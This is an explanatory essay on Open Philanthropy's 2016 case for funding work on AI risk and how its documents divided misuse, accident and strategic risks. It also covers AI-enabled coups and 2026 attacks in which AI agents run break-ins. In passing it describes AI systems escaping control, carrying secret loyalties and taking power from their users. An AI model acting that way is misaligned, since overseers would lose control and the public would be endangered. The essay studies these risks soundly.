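# Misuse, Power Shifts and Races in Open Philanthropy's 2016 Case on AI Risk

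## What was Open Philanthropy, and what did it decide about AI in 2016?

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organisation that for most of its history gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It funds work on global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and several other causes. In May 2016 it announced that risks from advanced artificial intelligence would be one of its major priorities that year. Few large private funders were working on the subject then. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led the organisation, made the case in public. He wrote that AI systems might go badly wrong by accident, that people might use powerful AI to do harm, and that institutions might race to deploy it without enough care.

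### The organisation and its money

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, in 2007. Four years later, Tuna and Moskovitz were setting up a foundation, Good Ventures, and came to GiveWell for advice. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, that meeting led to a joint project called GiveWell Labs. GiveWell recommended proven health charities to individual donors, while the staff of GiveWell Labs could look into any cause, anywhere, that seemed unusually promising. The project was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and Open Philanthropy in late 2019. It didn't separate from GiveWell until June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), so the two were still one operation when it made its 2016 decision about AI.

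For most of this time the team worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, and Coefficient Giving (2025) reported having helped them give over $4 billion. A funder in that position has the unusual problem of too few people who know where to put its money, and this shaped what Karnofsky decided to do about AI.

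### Three criteria and a taste for long odds

The organisation compares causes by three criteria, which Coefficient Giving describes as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money already goes to the problem, on the reasoning that an extra dollar does more where few others give. Tractability is how much progress further funding could bring.

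In April 2016, a month before the AI announcement, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Hits-based giving* that the organisation would support work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. A grant's expected value is the good it would do in each possible outcome, multiplied by the chance of that outcome and added up. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two $1 million grants. The first will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90 percent chance of doing nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. The second would prevent an expected 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths, so a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them.

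The organisation likes to cite as precedents the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming, which set off the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research that led to the contraceptive pill. People remember these gifts because they worked, so we can learn little from them about how many gifts fail for each one that succeeds. Coefficient Giving now lists some disappointments of its own, including advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, where legislators never authorised most of the proposed funding. It also concedes that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants.

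Long odds are easiest to accept when the stakes are enormous, as they are with global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) applied the term to risks bad enough to worsen humanity's path over the very long term, with outcomes ranging from a dramatic slowdown in the rise of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation or human extinction. Pandemics and nuclear war were the standard examples. Intelligent machines were on a short list of new technologies that might conceivably pose a threat.

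### How AI got onto the list

Karnofsky had known the argument about AI since 2007 but did not accept it for years, as he explained later in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. People he met through GiveWell introduced him to the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit whose staff held that a very powerful AI system need not have goals that match human values. Karnofsky found this interesting, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it, and he assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to write down. In 2012 he published a long critique with his best guess at the missing counterargument, which was that future AI might work as a "tool" that people consult rather than, as MIRI imagined, an "agent" that acts on its own goals.

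Karnofsky then looked for experts on the question. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI, and gathered from them that most of their colleagues had no interest in the question but no concrete reasons to dismiss it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made the argument at book length. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a real problem, and none of the researchers whose criticism Karnofsky read used his tool argument. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

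I think the change of mind was reasonable. If people had barely considered the question, their silence was no reason to dismiss the danger, though it doesn't show that the danger is real. And if nobody was an expert, nobody was well placed to correct Karnofsky.

Open Philanthropy built its written case over about three years. Staff began a "shallow investigation", their term for a brief first look, in January 2014, and paused it to attend a conference on the subject the next year. The result was a cause report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which a copy on the site of its parent organisation, GiveWell, dates to August 2015. The report already covered both misuse and accidents. It also described a small field, in which MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year and the largest recent gift was $10 million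 from Elon Musk.

Karnofsky then published two posts in May 2016. The first, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), defines the kind of AI he had in mind and estimates when it might arrive. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* later stated that this post supersedes the 2015 report. The second post has the same main title as that report, with the subtitle *The Philanthropic Opportunity*, and argues for making AI a priority. The last document in the sequence is a talk given the following year by Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of the area.

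### Transformative AI and the 10 percent estimate

Karnofsky's term was "transformative AI", which he defined roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, under which AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of these descriptions:

- It could do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, and that technology goes on to drive a change of the required size.
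- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the technology that drives the change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The definition is looser than "artificial general intelligence", a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. A system that excelled only at reading scientific papers and designing experiments might qualify, and so might a narrow surveillance system, depending on how things developed. Karnofsky included surveillance systems because their risks could be different and still deserve attention, though someone concerned only with superhuman minds with goals of their own would have little reason to include them.

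Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, a view he called moderately robust. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 1 percent. He had three kinds of evidence and thought poorly of the first two. The first was a 2014 survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked leading researchers when there would be a 10 percent chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034, both within his 20 years, but he suspected that respondents had answered without much thought. The second was projections of when computers would match the brain's processing power, from which he learned little about what the software would be able to do.

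He relied most on conversations with three technical advisers, who were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people manage and that researchers could not yet reproduce in machines. The list turned out fairly short, and many of the problems seemed as though they might be solved by the same methods or by further work on deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress. A long and varied list, with each item needing its own breakthrough, would have made transformative AI seem remote. Three other early-career researchers joined the exercise, and the combined view of the six pointed to a probability of 10 percent or more.

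The advisers were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who were then at Google Brain, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Amodei went on to OpenAI, and in 2021 he and Olah co-founded Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Amodei runs the company, and Olah leads its research on the inner workings of neural networks. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024, and *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had hired him to work on its safety strategy.

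Karnofsky acknowledged in 2016 that this evidence was weak. The advisers were close friends of his, junior in their field and not a representative sample, and he did not expect outsiders to find the estimate convincing when most of the conversations behind it were undocumented. But he denied that he had settled on 10 percent just to avoid saying zero. He had long objected to arguments that multiply a tiny, made-up probability by a huge payoff, and he said he would give 5 percent or less to other bold claims about the next 20 years, such as the claim that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat. He wrote that without the estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a less urgent one.

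A year later, Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, restated the figure as a more than 10 percent chance by 2036, so that the date would not move later each time someone repeated the estimate. Half of that period has now passed, and the estimate looks cautious. Open Philanthropy staff noted in a later guide to the organisation's AI writings that rapid advances had led many experts to predict that transformative AI may arrive earlier than previously thought.

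### A bet of staff time

Open Philanthropy's commitment to AI in May 2016 was mostly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the second of the two posts, Karnofsky called AI a larger bet for the year than any other focus area, measured in senior staff hours. He was not sure he would find any very large grants to make. He normally preferred causes with plenty of "shovel-ready" opportunities (grants that staff could investigate quickly), and AI had few. He promised a formal review in about a year.

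Karnofsky rated AI very highly on importance. He expected it to do good on balance, but he judged the stakes to be qualitatively higher than those in any of the organisation's work on US policy, even after allowing for a 90 percent chance that nothing transformative would arrive within twenty years. Twenty years is also soon for a philanthropist, because new fields of research grow slowly. On neglectedness, he saw a handful of small organisations working on AI risk, most of them with ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research.

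His main doubt had been tractability, because the technology might be more than a century away and early work could be useless by then. The shorter timeline eased that doubt, as did conversations that convinced him researchers could start at once on technical problems related to accidents. He was more tentative about misuse and policy, where he had only had initial conversations about which risks to worry about. In both areas, he argued, funding early research would leave more people who understood the subject, even if the research itself came to nothing.

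To test the plan, his team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside their circle and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had feared, which Karnofsky found modestly encouraging. It justified no more than modest encouragement, because most of the researchers had given the subject little thought and a few prominent people whom he expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk. He listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. He also thought it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good", for instance by feeding alarmist press coverage that led to premature regulation.

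In his 2017 talk, Dewey reported that AI still took up a lot of senior staff time and that other funders had not rushed to fund it. He said technical research was going better than expected because university departments already had people with the right skills. He could find no such natural home for the study of how governments and companies should respond to transformative AI, and said "we're not really sure how to build this field".

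## How did the documents divide the risks?

Open Philanthropy divided the risks of advanced AI in three different ways between 2015 and 2017. In its 2015 report, it separated loss of control over AI systems from threats to "peace, security, and privacy", and added a short list of other concerns. In May 2016, Karnofsky grouped the risks into misuse risks, accident risks and other risks. In his 2017 talk, Dewey divided them into strategic risks, which come from the way governments and companies react to the prospect of transformative AI, and misalignment risks, which come from AI systems that don't reliably do what their operators want.

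All three texts have a class for AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. They classify the other dangers differently, and some dangers do not appear in every text. In the 2016 case, Karnofsky gave misuse its own class, mentioned racing in a single sentence about accidents, and did not discuss the balance of power between states. The division into three separate strategic risks (misuse, shifts of power and races) comes from Dewey's later talk and is easy to attribute to Karnofsky by mistake.

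| Danger | 2015 report | Karnofsky, May 2016 | Dewey, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system pursues a goal nobody intended | Loss of control | Accident risks | Misalignment risks |
| Terrorists or other small groups attack with AI | Peace, security and privacy | Misuse risks | Only in the questions afterwards |
| A government or company uses AI to dominate others | Peace, security and privacy | Misuse risks | Strategic risks |
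| Expected advances unsettle deterrence or provoke a war | Peace, security and privacy | Absent | Strategic risks |
| Developers race and skip precautions | Absent | Accident risks | Strategic risks |
| People lose jobs and inequality grows | Other concerns | Other risks | Only in the questions afterwards |
| AI systems may deserve legal or moral standing | Other concerns | Absent | Absent |

### From "security" to "misuse"

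In 2015, staff sorted the dangers mainly by who would be in charge of the AI. They twice listed the same superhuman abilities, including programming, strategic planning, social influence and cybersecurity. Under loss of control, an AI agent might use these abilities to gain power over people. Under peace, security and privacy, a government or other organisation might use them as tools.

The 2015 report gives three examples in its security category. Governments might use machine learning to analyse the vast amounts of surveillance data they collect. Armies or terrorists might mount cyberattacks, which would have more targets as everyday devices go online. A country might use an AI system to improve or even run its military strategy, which could destabilise relations between nuclear powers if a rival anticipated it.

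A year later Karnofsky replaced this list of settings with a simpler idea, that powerful technology might fall into the hands of "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions". His category is broader than the old one in one respect, because it includes any technology that AI helps people invent, whether or not it has an obvious military use. But it requires a wrongdoer, and deterrence can break down without one. In the 2015 example, the trouble starts when one country merely expects another to make an advance, before anyone has misused anything.

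That may be why the 2016 post doesn't discuss deterrence, though Karnofsky never explained the omission. The closest he came to the subject was a remark that robotics could have major implications for warfare, in a list of developments that might matter even if they fell short of transformative AI. The omission is odd because Dario Amodei, who was still advising Open Philanthropy in 2016, had suggested, according to the 2015 staff, that this issue might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, though also one of the hardest to do anything about.

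The 2016 case also left out a danger that staff had listed under loss of control in 2015. They had quoted Jacob Steinhardt on the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within an hour while automated systems did much of the trading. Steinhardt worried that as such systems grew more complex, people might lose the ability to understand them or step in, even in government and the running of the economy. This danger involves no single rogue machine or malicious person, and it would have fitted Karnofsky's class of "other risks", which he defined as harm from the widespread use of AI and not from any particular accident or misuse. The only example he developed there was the automation of jobs.

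### One sentence about racing

The 2015 staff did not discuss races to build AI. Karnofsky did so in 2016, but only after a long explanation of how accidents might happen. He wrote that bad behaviour by an AI system might be hard to tell apart from clever behaviour, and might appear only in complicated real situations that testing had missed. Preventing it could take a lot of time and effort, and institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems might not take sufficient precautions.

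Karnofsky treated racing as a reason to expect more accidents, not as a danger in its own right. He didn't say whether he meant companies or states, and he didn't mention an arms race or a country that strikes first because it fears falling behind. He also wrote that unexpectedly fast progress could amplify all the risks by giving society less time to prepare, but that would be true even with only one developer and no race.

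The confusion probably comes in part from the 2016 post's use of the word "strategic" to describe a kind of work. Karnofsky wanted more institutions to study "strategic and policy considerations". They would imagine different ways that transformative AI might arrive, ask how governments, companies and researchers should respond to each, and look for early signs of which one was coming. He planned to fund this analysis alongside technical research on accidents. Misuse was the only risk he named as part of the strategic analysis.

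In 2016, Karnofsky roughly divided the work into technical and strategic halves, and separately divided the risks into misuse, accidents and other risks. Dewey's later scheme looks much more like the division of the work.

### What Dewey put together

Dewey started by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, when people came to depend on new sources of energy for most of what they did in the world. He thought that humanity might similarly come to exert most of its influence through AI. Governments and companies that foresaw this would have a chance to gain influence, and a reason to fear losing it, before the technology was finished.

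That premise leads to several dangers. Countries might start conflicts pre-emptively. Governments might race each other, and so might companies. Whoever got well ahead might use the advantage against the interests of most people, changing how the world distributes resources and rights. Dewey also repeated the link between racing and accidents, since developers who spend time and money on safety have less to spend on speed. This was the first of the three texts to group conflict, races and the abuse of an AI lead under one name.

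Dewey still used the word "misuse", but for a part of strategic risk, and he applied it to a government or company with a strong lead in AI. His main account doesn't include the terrorists from the 2016 post, and he discussed a similar actor only when an audience member asked whether AI research should be open or closed. He answered that people who worry about a small group gaining too much influence may want more openness, because it spreads the technology. People who worry that attack is easier than defence, so that one hostile actor could do immense harm, will probably want less. He declined to choose between these positions without much more detailed study. His answer is a good reason to treat the two dangers separately, at least when deciding what to do about them, even though both depend on how people choose to use AI.

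Dewey's grouping made more sense as a guide to hiring and grants. Misalignment was a problem for machine learning researchers, while strategic risk called for people who knew geopolitics and the history of technology policy and could follow forecasts from AI developers. Dewey said he put strategic risks first in the talk because the effective altruism community had historically emphasized them less.

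Karnofsky did not use the scheme at a public event in San Francisco in December 2017. According to the transcript (GiveWell, 2018), he briefly described two kinds of AI risk. He said it would be very bad if a country such as North Korea were the first to develop or deploy extremely capable AI, and that carelessly designed AI could cause catastrophic accidents. He didn't mention races. He was introducing many causes in a few minutes, so the omission isn't evidence that he had stopped worrying about races, but it does suggest that "strategic risk" had not become the standard way to explain the programme.

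The 2016 wording has lasted better. Open Philanthropy's programme page, which is undated but reports more than 240 grants, lists "misuse, accidents, or harmful societal effects". Coefficient Giving's current page on the subject, in a March 2026 copy on the reference site Longterm Wiki, lists "misuse, accidents, loss of control, and other problems". The newer list separates accidents from loss of control, although Karnofsky had treated a system that escaped human control as the worst kind of accident.

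### Why lost jobs ranked lower

The staff had not looked closely at unemployment when they wrote the 2015 report, and mentioned it alongside the legal and moral standing of AI systems as something they might investigate later. Karnofsky took it more seriously in 2016. He thought automation might turn out very well, but could also greatly increase inequality and leave many people with worse work. Even so, he was "tentatively less likely" to focus on it than on misuse or accidents, because he expected it to come gradually, do less extreme damage, and attract more attention from others.

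Open Philanthropy's standard for an extreme risk was very high. At an event in June 2017, Karnofsky told a questioner that the global refugee crisis was a tragedy but not a global catastrophic risk, according to a transcript from GiveWell (2017). He was looking for things that might leave no humans alive or change how the whole world order works. He said climate change qualified only because the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, might be wrong. By this standard, very high unemployment would not qualify either, unless it also brought down the political order.

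The claim that job losses would be gradual is harder to defend, and Karnofsky himself weakened it a year later. In New York in May 2017, someone asked him about the short-term economic effects of AI (GiveWell, 2017). He replied that once AI systems could do half of human jobs, they might be very close to doing all of them. He argued that the brains of the most and least capable people don't differ much, and that little evolution separates even humans from chimpanzees. He said AI's abilities might also suddenly "snap into place" and let it work in ordinary human settings. He thought no one could say with confidence that the milder economic effects would come first.

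Karnofsky concluded from this that the most dramatic effects of AI, rather than lost jobs, deserved more attention, because they might come with no more warning than the mild ones. The reasoning holds up. If automation is slow, society has time to respond, and if it is sudden and nearly complete, the technology that takes the jobs will also be powerful enough to raise the dangers of misuse and accidents. Lost jobs rank lower in both cases, provided that misuse and accidents really are much worse. But the ranking now depends on how bad the outcomes are and who else is working on them, rather than on a forecast that automation will be gradual.

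An AI system could meet the definition of transformative AI simply by doing the work in most existing jobs at a similar cost, so Karnofsky considered mass automation a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. He still ranked its most direct harm below the others, which is consistent with the definition because he ranked harms by the size of the possible disaster rather than the size of the change.

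In New York, Karnofsky said he was less sure about unemployment than about a trend he thought was already under way, in which the gains from growth went increasingly to the best-off. He was interested in funding forecasts of which tasks AI would be able to do and when, and research on what retraining and education people would need. But he added that this was "not our top priority in the area".

Dewey approached employment differently when an audience member asked about it, treating lost jobs as a possible cause of strategic risk. Self-driving cars had been slow to spread even after the technology improved, and he thought regulation and the time it takes to reorganise a market might delay other kinds of automation in the same way. The delay could lead to a big jump once those obstacles were gone. He was interested in the political response. If self-driving trucks put American drivers out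 of work, the government might react dramatically to AI in general, and he wanted to fund someone to study whether it would.

Open Philanthropy later seemed a little more worried about effects on society. On its programme page, it wrote that risks from misuse, accidents or harmful societal effects "could plausibly reach the level of global catastrophic risks", without describing societal effects as less likely to do so. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* still argues that philanthropists should concentrate on the worst cases, partly because firms have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety and security.

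### Which was worse, misuse or accidents?

The 2015 staff thought that threats to peace, security and privacy were "potentially as important" as loss of control. They attributed this judgment to a conversation with Amodei, who reviewed that part of the report and approved the paragraph. The judgment was tentative, and at the end of the report they listed the size of the risk from intentional misuse, compared with that of losing control of a misaligned agent, among their questions for further investigation.

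Loss of control nonetheless gets far more space in the report. The staff set out Nick Bostrom's argument, two of his scenarios and seven further considerations, but gave three examples for the security class. They said security got less space because MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not made it a major focus, and because there was less analysis and debate to draw on. The extra space is therefore weak evidence that the staff thought loss of control was the greater danger.

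In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he did not think misuse scenarios should dominate thinking about the consequences of AI, "any more than for any other powerful technology". He was comparing AI with other technologies, in a post that repeatedly mentions AI's benefits, and was not treating misuse as less important than other AI risks. He added that it was worth asking what people could do early to avoid misuse. When he later named the risks with the highest stakes, he listed misuse and accidents together, without ranking one above the other.

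Parts of the post even give misuse more weight than accidents. Karnofsky called the potential damage from misuse "nearly limitless" and was particularly interested in frameworks for preventing it. He thought the risk of a catastrophic accident applied only to certain kinds of transformative AI, and his rough impression was that such an accident was not very likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take. He gave no comparable estimate for misuse, so readers can't tell which risk he thought had the greater expected harm.

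In practice he was readier to act on accidents, where researchers had technical problems they could start on. He also worried that people paid to talk about misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible, and so encourage premature regulation. He had also come to the subject through accidents. In Open Philanthropy's account of how he changed his mind, the risk he describes coming to accept is the problem of giving AI systems the right values.

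He had one argument for technical research that connected accidents and misuse. If researchers found promising ways to prevent accidents, people could give more attention to misuse. If they found that the problems were hard, the research would be extremely valuable for its own sake. This is a reason to begin with accidents, but it does not show that accidents are worse. The research also helps with misuse only if enough time remains after researchers learn how hard accidents are to prevent.

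When a questioner suggested that strategic considerations might be the biggest risk, given how much a group could gain by winning a race, Dewey neither accepted nor rejected the ranking. He replied that experts should work out plans in advance so that nobody had to invent a strategy in a last-minute panic. On misalignment, he reported that some researchers expected to solve the problem in the ordinary course of making AI useful, while others saw many open problems and had no idea how to approach them. With so much disagreement about misalignment and little research on the strategic risks, Open Philanthropy had no firm basis for saying which danger was larger.

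## How was misuse supposed to lead to catastrophe, and what has happened since?

Karnofsky argued briefly in 2016 that AI could help people develop an extremely powerful technology much sooner than they otherwise would, and that the wrong people could get hold of it and do damage that might be permanent. Other writers have since worked out parts of this argument in far more detail. By late 2026, criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI agents to break into computer systems. AI has made such attacks cheaper and more frequent, but nobody has used it to cause a global catastrophe.

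### From a powerful technology to permanent damage

Karnofsky thought that one of the main ways AI might transform the world was by inventing other technologies, though he did not say which technology he feared. He claimed that the damage could be nearly limitless, provided that AI sped up a powerful enough technology by a large enough amount. He also wrote that the risks did not apply to the AI systems of 2016.

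Karnofsky gave little support for the idea that the technology would end up in the wrong hands. Governments and large companies usually get new technology before criminals do, and have reason to prepare defences. For a catastrophe, a hostile group would have to get there first, or attack would have to be so much easier than defence that a head start hardly helped. Very fast research makes both more likely, because it leaves defenders less time. But Karnofsky also expected that once transformative AI was very close, many people would be intensely aware of the risks and work to reduce them. If he was right, most attempts at misuse should fall well short of catastrophe.

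He also did not explain what would make the damage permanent. An attack, such as an engineered pandemic, might kill so many people that civilisation never recovered, or a ruler might gain so much power that no one could ever end the regime. A small group of terrorists might carry out such an attack but could hardly establish such a regime, because that requires the ability to govern.

Misuse could also come sooner than a loss of control. In the 2015 report, staff thought that people could lose control only of an AI system that reasoned across an extremely broad range of subjects and chose its own actions. They also thought that a narrower system, such as one that only analysed scientific papers and proposed experiments, could change the world significantly before anyone built the broader kind. A terrorist or a dictator could use the narrower system too. The staff did not conclude that misuse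 could come first, but it follows from what they wrote, and it is a good reason not to put off work on misuse until researchers have dealt with accidents.

### Outsiders and insiders

Karnofsky listed authoritarians and terrorists together, but they would misuse AI in different ways. Terrorists and criminals are outsiders who don't run the leading AI systems, so they have to buy, steal or download what they use. Rulers, generals and the heads of AI companies are insiders who already have access and some legitimate authority, and they might use AI to gain more power or keep what they have. Restricting public access to AI systems may stop an outsider, but it wouldn't stop a company head who controls those systems.

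The 2015 staff came close to this distinction when they wrote that AI could be "weaponized or used as a tool for social control". Their surveillance example concerns insiders, and their cyberattack example could involve either kind of misuser. To show that cyberattacks were becoming more common, they quoted Jacob Steinhardt, whose recent examples were all attacks by states (Russia on Ukraine, North Korea on Sony, and China on an American government office). In an August 2015 conversation, the staff also asked Steinhardt whether any computer security research might take decades and matter only once AI was much more advanced (Coefficient Giving, 2015).

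In 2016 Karnofsky suggested that policy institutions could start with nearer-term problems, such as limiting the misuse of drones and advanced surveillance, and work up to transformative AI. These two problems cover both kinds of misuser, since a cheap drone mostly adds to what a small group can do and surveillance mostly helps a government. The lessons from drones may not apply well to AI, because governments can register or confiscate a drone, while anyone can copy software almost for free.

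### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the first long study of the subject, grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, security firms and the AI company OpenAI. One of them, Helen Toner, worked at Open Philanthropy, and two others, Steinhardt and Amodei, had advised it. The report therefore develops Open Philanthropy's concern with help from some of the same people, and isn't independent confirmation of that concern.

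Brundage and colleagues covered much less than Karnofsky had. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases in which someone meant to undermine another's security. They left out races between developers and wars that escalate because of fast autonomous weapons, although they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". They did not try to show that misuse could end civilisation. What they offered was an account of how AI changes ordinary crime, warfare and repression, and they expected three changes:

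- Existing threats would grow, because AI would do work that had needed human labour and skill. More people could carry out a given attack, more often and against more targets.
- New threats would appear. AI might do things that are impractical for people, such as steering a swarm of thousands of tiny drones, and attackers could exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use.
- The typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace to anyone.

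Existing threats would grow because AI could end a trade-off between scale and success. A criminal can send the same crude email to a million people, but it rarely works. Studying one victim and writing a message that this person will believe, which is called spear phishing, takes hours, too long to repeat a million times. If AI can do the studying and the writing, the criminal no longer has to choose. This matters even if the software is worse than a skilled fraudster. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, which announced the report, includes a warning about AI that performs worse than people but is much easier to scale up than human labour.

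Brundage and colleagues applied this reasoning to three areas. Digital security covered hacking and fraud, including impersonation with synthetic speech. Physical security covered armed drones and attackers who make self-driving cars crash. Political security covered mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. They were most concerned about these political threats in authoritarian states, but thought democracies might also find it harder to hold truthful public debates. Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) told readers to expect rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade.

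The report's four main recommendations are quite general. It urges policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and AI researchers to take seriously that others could misuse their work. It also recommends borrowing good practice from fields with longer experience of the problem, such as computer security, and bringing more kinds of people into the discussion. Its ideas for further research are more specific. One is to assess the risks of some research before publishing it. Another is "central access licensing", in which people use an AI system through a service that its developer controls, without getting a copy. Leading AI companies now sell access to their models in much the same way. A company can then refuse or cut off a dangerous customer, but it can't stop people from using models that someone else has released for download.

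### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep the state running, and these people can refuse. The researcher Tom Davidson, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, has studied what might happen if AI systems could do their jobs. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, interviewed him about three ways in which a few people might take power:

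- In a military coup, they subvert the armed forces that a country already has.
- With self-built hard power, a private group develops its own AI-controlled forces.
- In what Davidson calls autocratisation, elected leaders use AI to dismantle the checks and balances that constrain them.

The plotters might prepare any of these while building the AI. Someone with enough influence over a system's development could give it a secret loyalty, so that it seemed to serve its official users but would obey someone else at a critical moment. An army that bought such a system could not easily find out. Davidson thinks the danger also depends on how far AI takes over AI research, how quickly its abilities improve and how transparent AI developers are. If a company's systems improve very fast and do most of the research themselves, fewer employees will know what its leaders can do or be in a position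 to object.

Karnofsky imagined that AI would speed up the invention of a dangerous technology, but Davidson's plotters may not need a new invention, because AI systems replace the people whose cooperation they would otherwise need. Their rule could also last for this reason. Popular revolts often succeed when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, and a regime that relied on machines would not face that problem.

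Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, developed the argument at length and proposed safeguards. They want developers to set and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, to check their systems for secret loyalties, and to share the most capable systems among several institutions so that no small group has sole access. This sharing can be narrower than the openness that Dewey discussed in 2017, which would also help terrorists. A company can give a parliament, a court and a rival ministry access to a system without releasing it to everyone, so protecting against insiders need not weaken protection against outsiders.

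A commenter on the same work argued that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control the systems during the coup. If the systems had goals of their own, the plotters would have made it very easy for the systems to take over instead. The objection doesn't make a coup any less dangerous for everyone else, and an ambitious leader might well ignore it.

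Most of this is still a forecast, since it depends on AI that could do much of the work of an army or a civil service. Autocratisation seems likely to come first, because an elected leader who already commands the police and the ministries needs less help from AI. Coefficient Giving now puts a similar worry near the top of its list, that authoritarian governments will use advanced surveillance and personalised propaganda to make their control permanent.

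### Cyberattacks in 2026

The best evidence on misuse so far concerns hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, changed its assessment over the autumn of 2026. In September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months, although experts had still not seen attackers exploit the new flaws as quickly as they were being discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

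Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Yet this rise had gone unnoticed at the beginning of November. That may be because victims take time to discover and report attacks, and because the earlier statements compared attacks with an enormous surge in known flaws.

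The attackers use software that security teams designed for testing their defences. It directs an AI model through the stages of a break-in, and the model chooses what to try next. According to the NCSC, the attackers either run the software on cheap models that anyone can download or buy illegal access to other companies' models from resellers. This is the weak point of the central access that Brundage and colleagues proposed. The software works faster and searches more thoroughly than a human attacker, and it costs less to run on many targets at once.

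In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC reported that attackers were using AI tools to exploit familiar weaknesses faster, and that standard precautions would have prevented nearly every attack it had seen. The tools also generate a lot of network activity, so defenders can spot them fairly easily, although the NCSC warned that later versions might be harder to detect.

In a November alert, which JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted, the FBI emphasised how little skill an attacker now needs. It described a free tool that lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. Attackers had used the tool to steal personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. Its developer took it down in October,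 after reports of the attacks, but other people had already copied it and someone was selling a commercial version. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 installations on the open internet.

On 5 December the FBI followed with a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes a shift toward largely automated attacks, with campaigns around the world since at least October. The title sounds more alarming than it should because the FBI writes "super intelligence" where others would write "artificial intelligence". Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that this wording is due to an executive order from President Trump. The warning also refers to attacks on "critical infrastructure sectors", but these include government offices and police forces,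 so the phrase does not mean that anyone lost electricity. According to Skinner, the FBI did not name the agencies that hackers had targeted or say who was responsible. Another federal agency had responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools that week or earlier.

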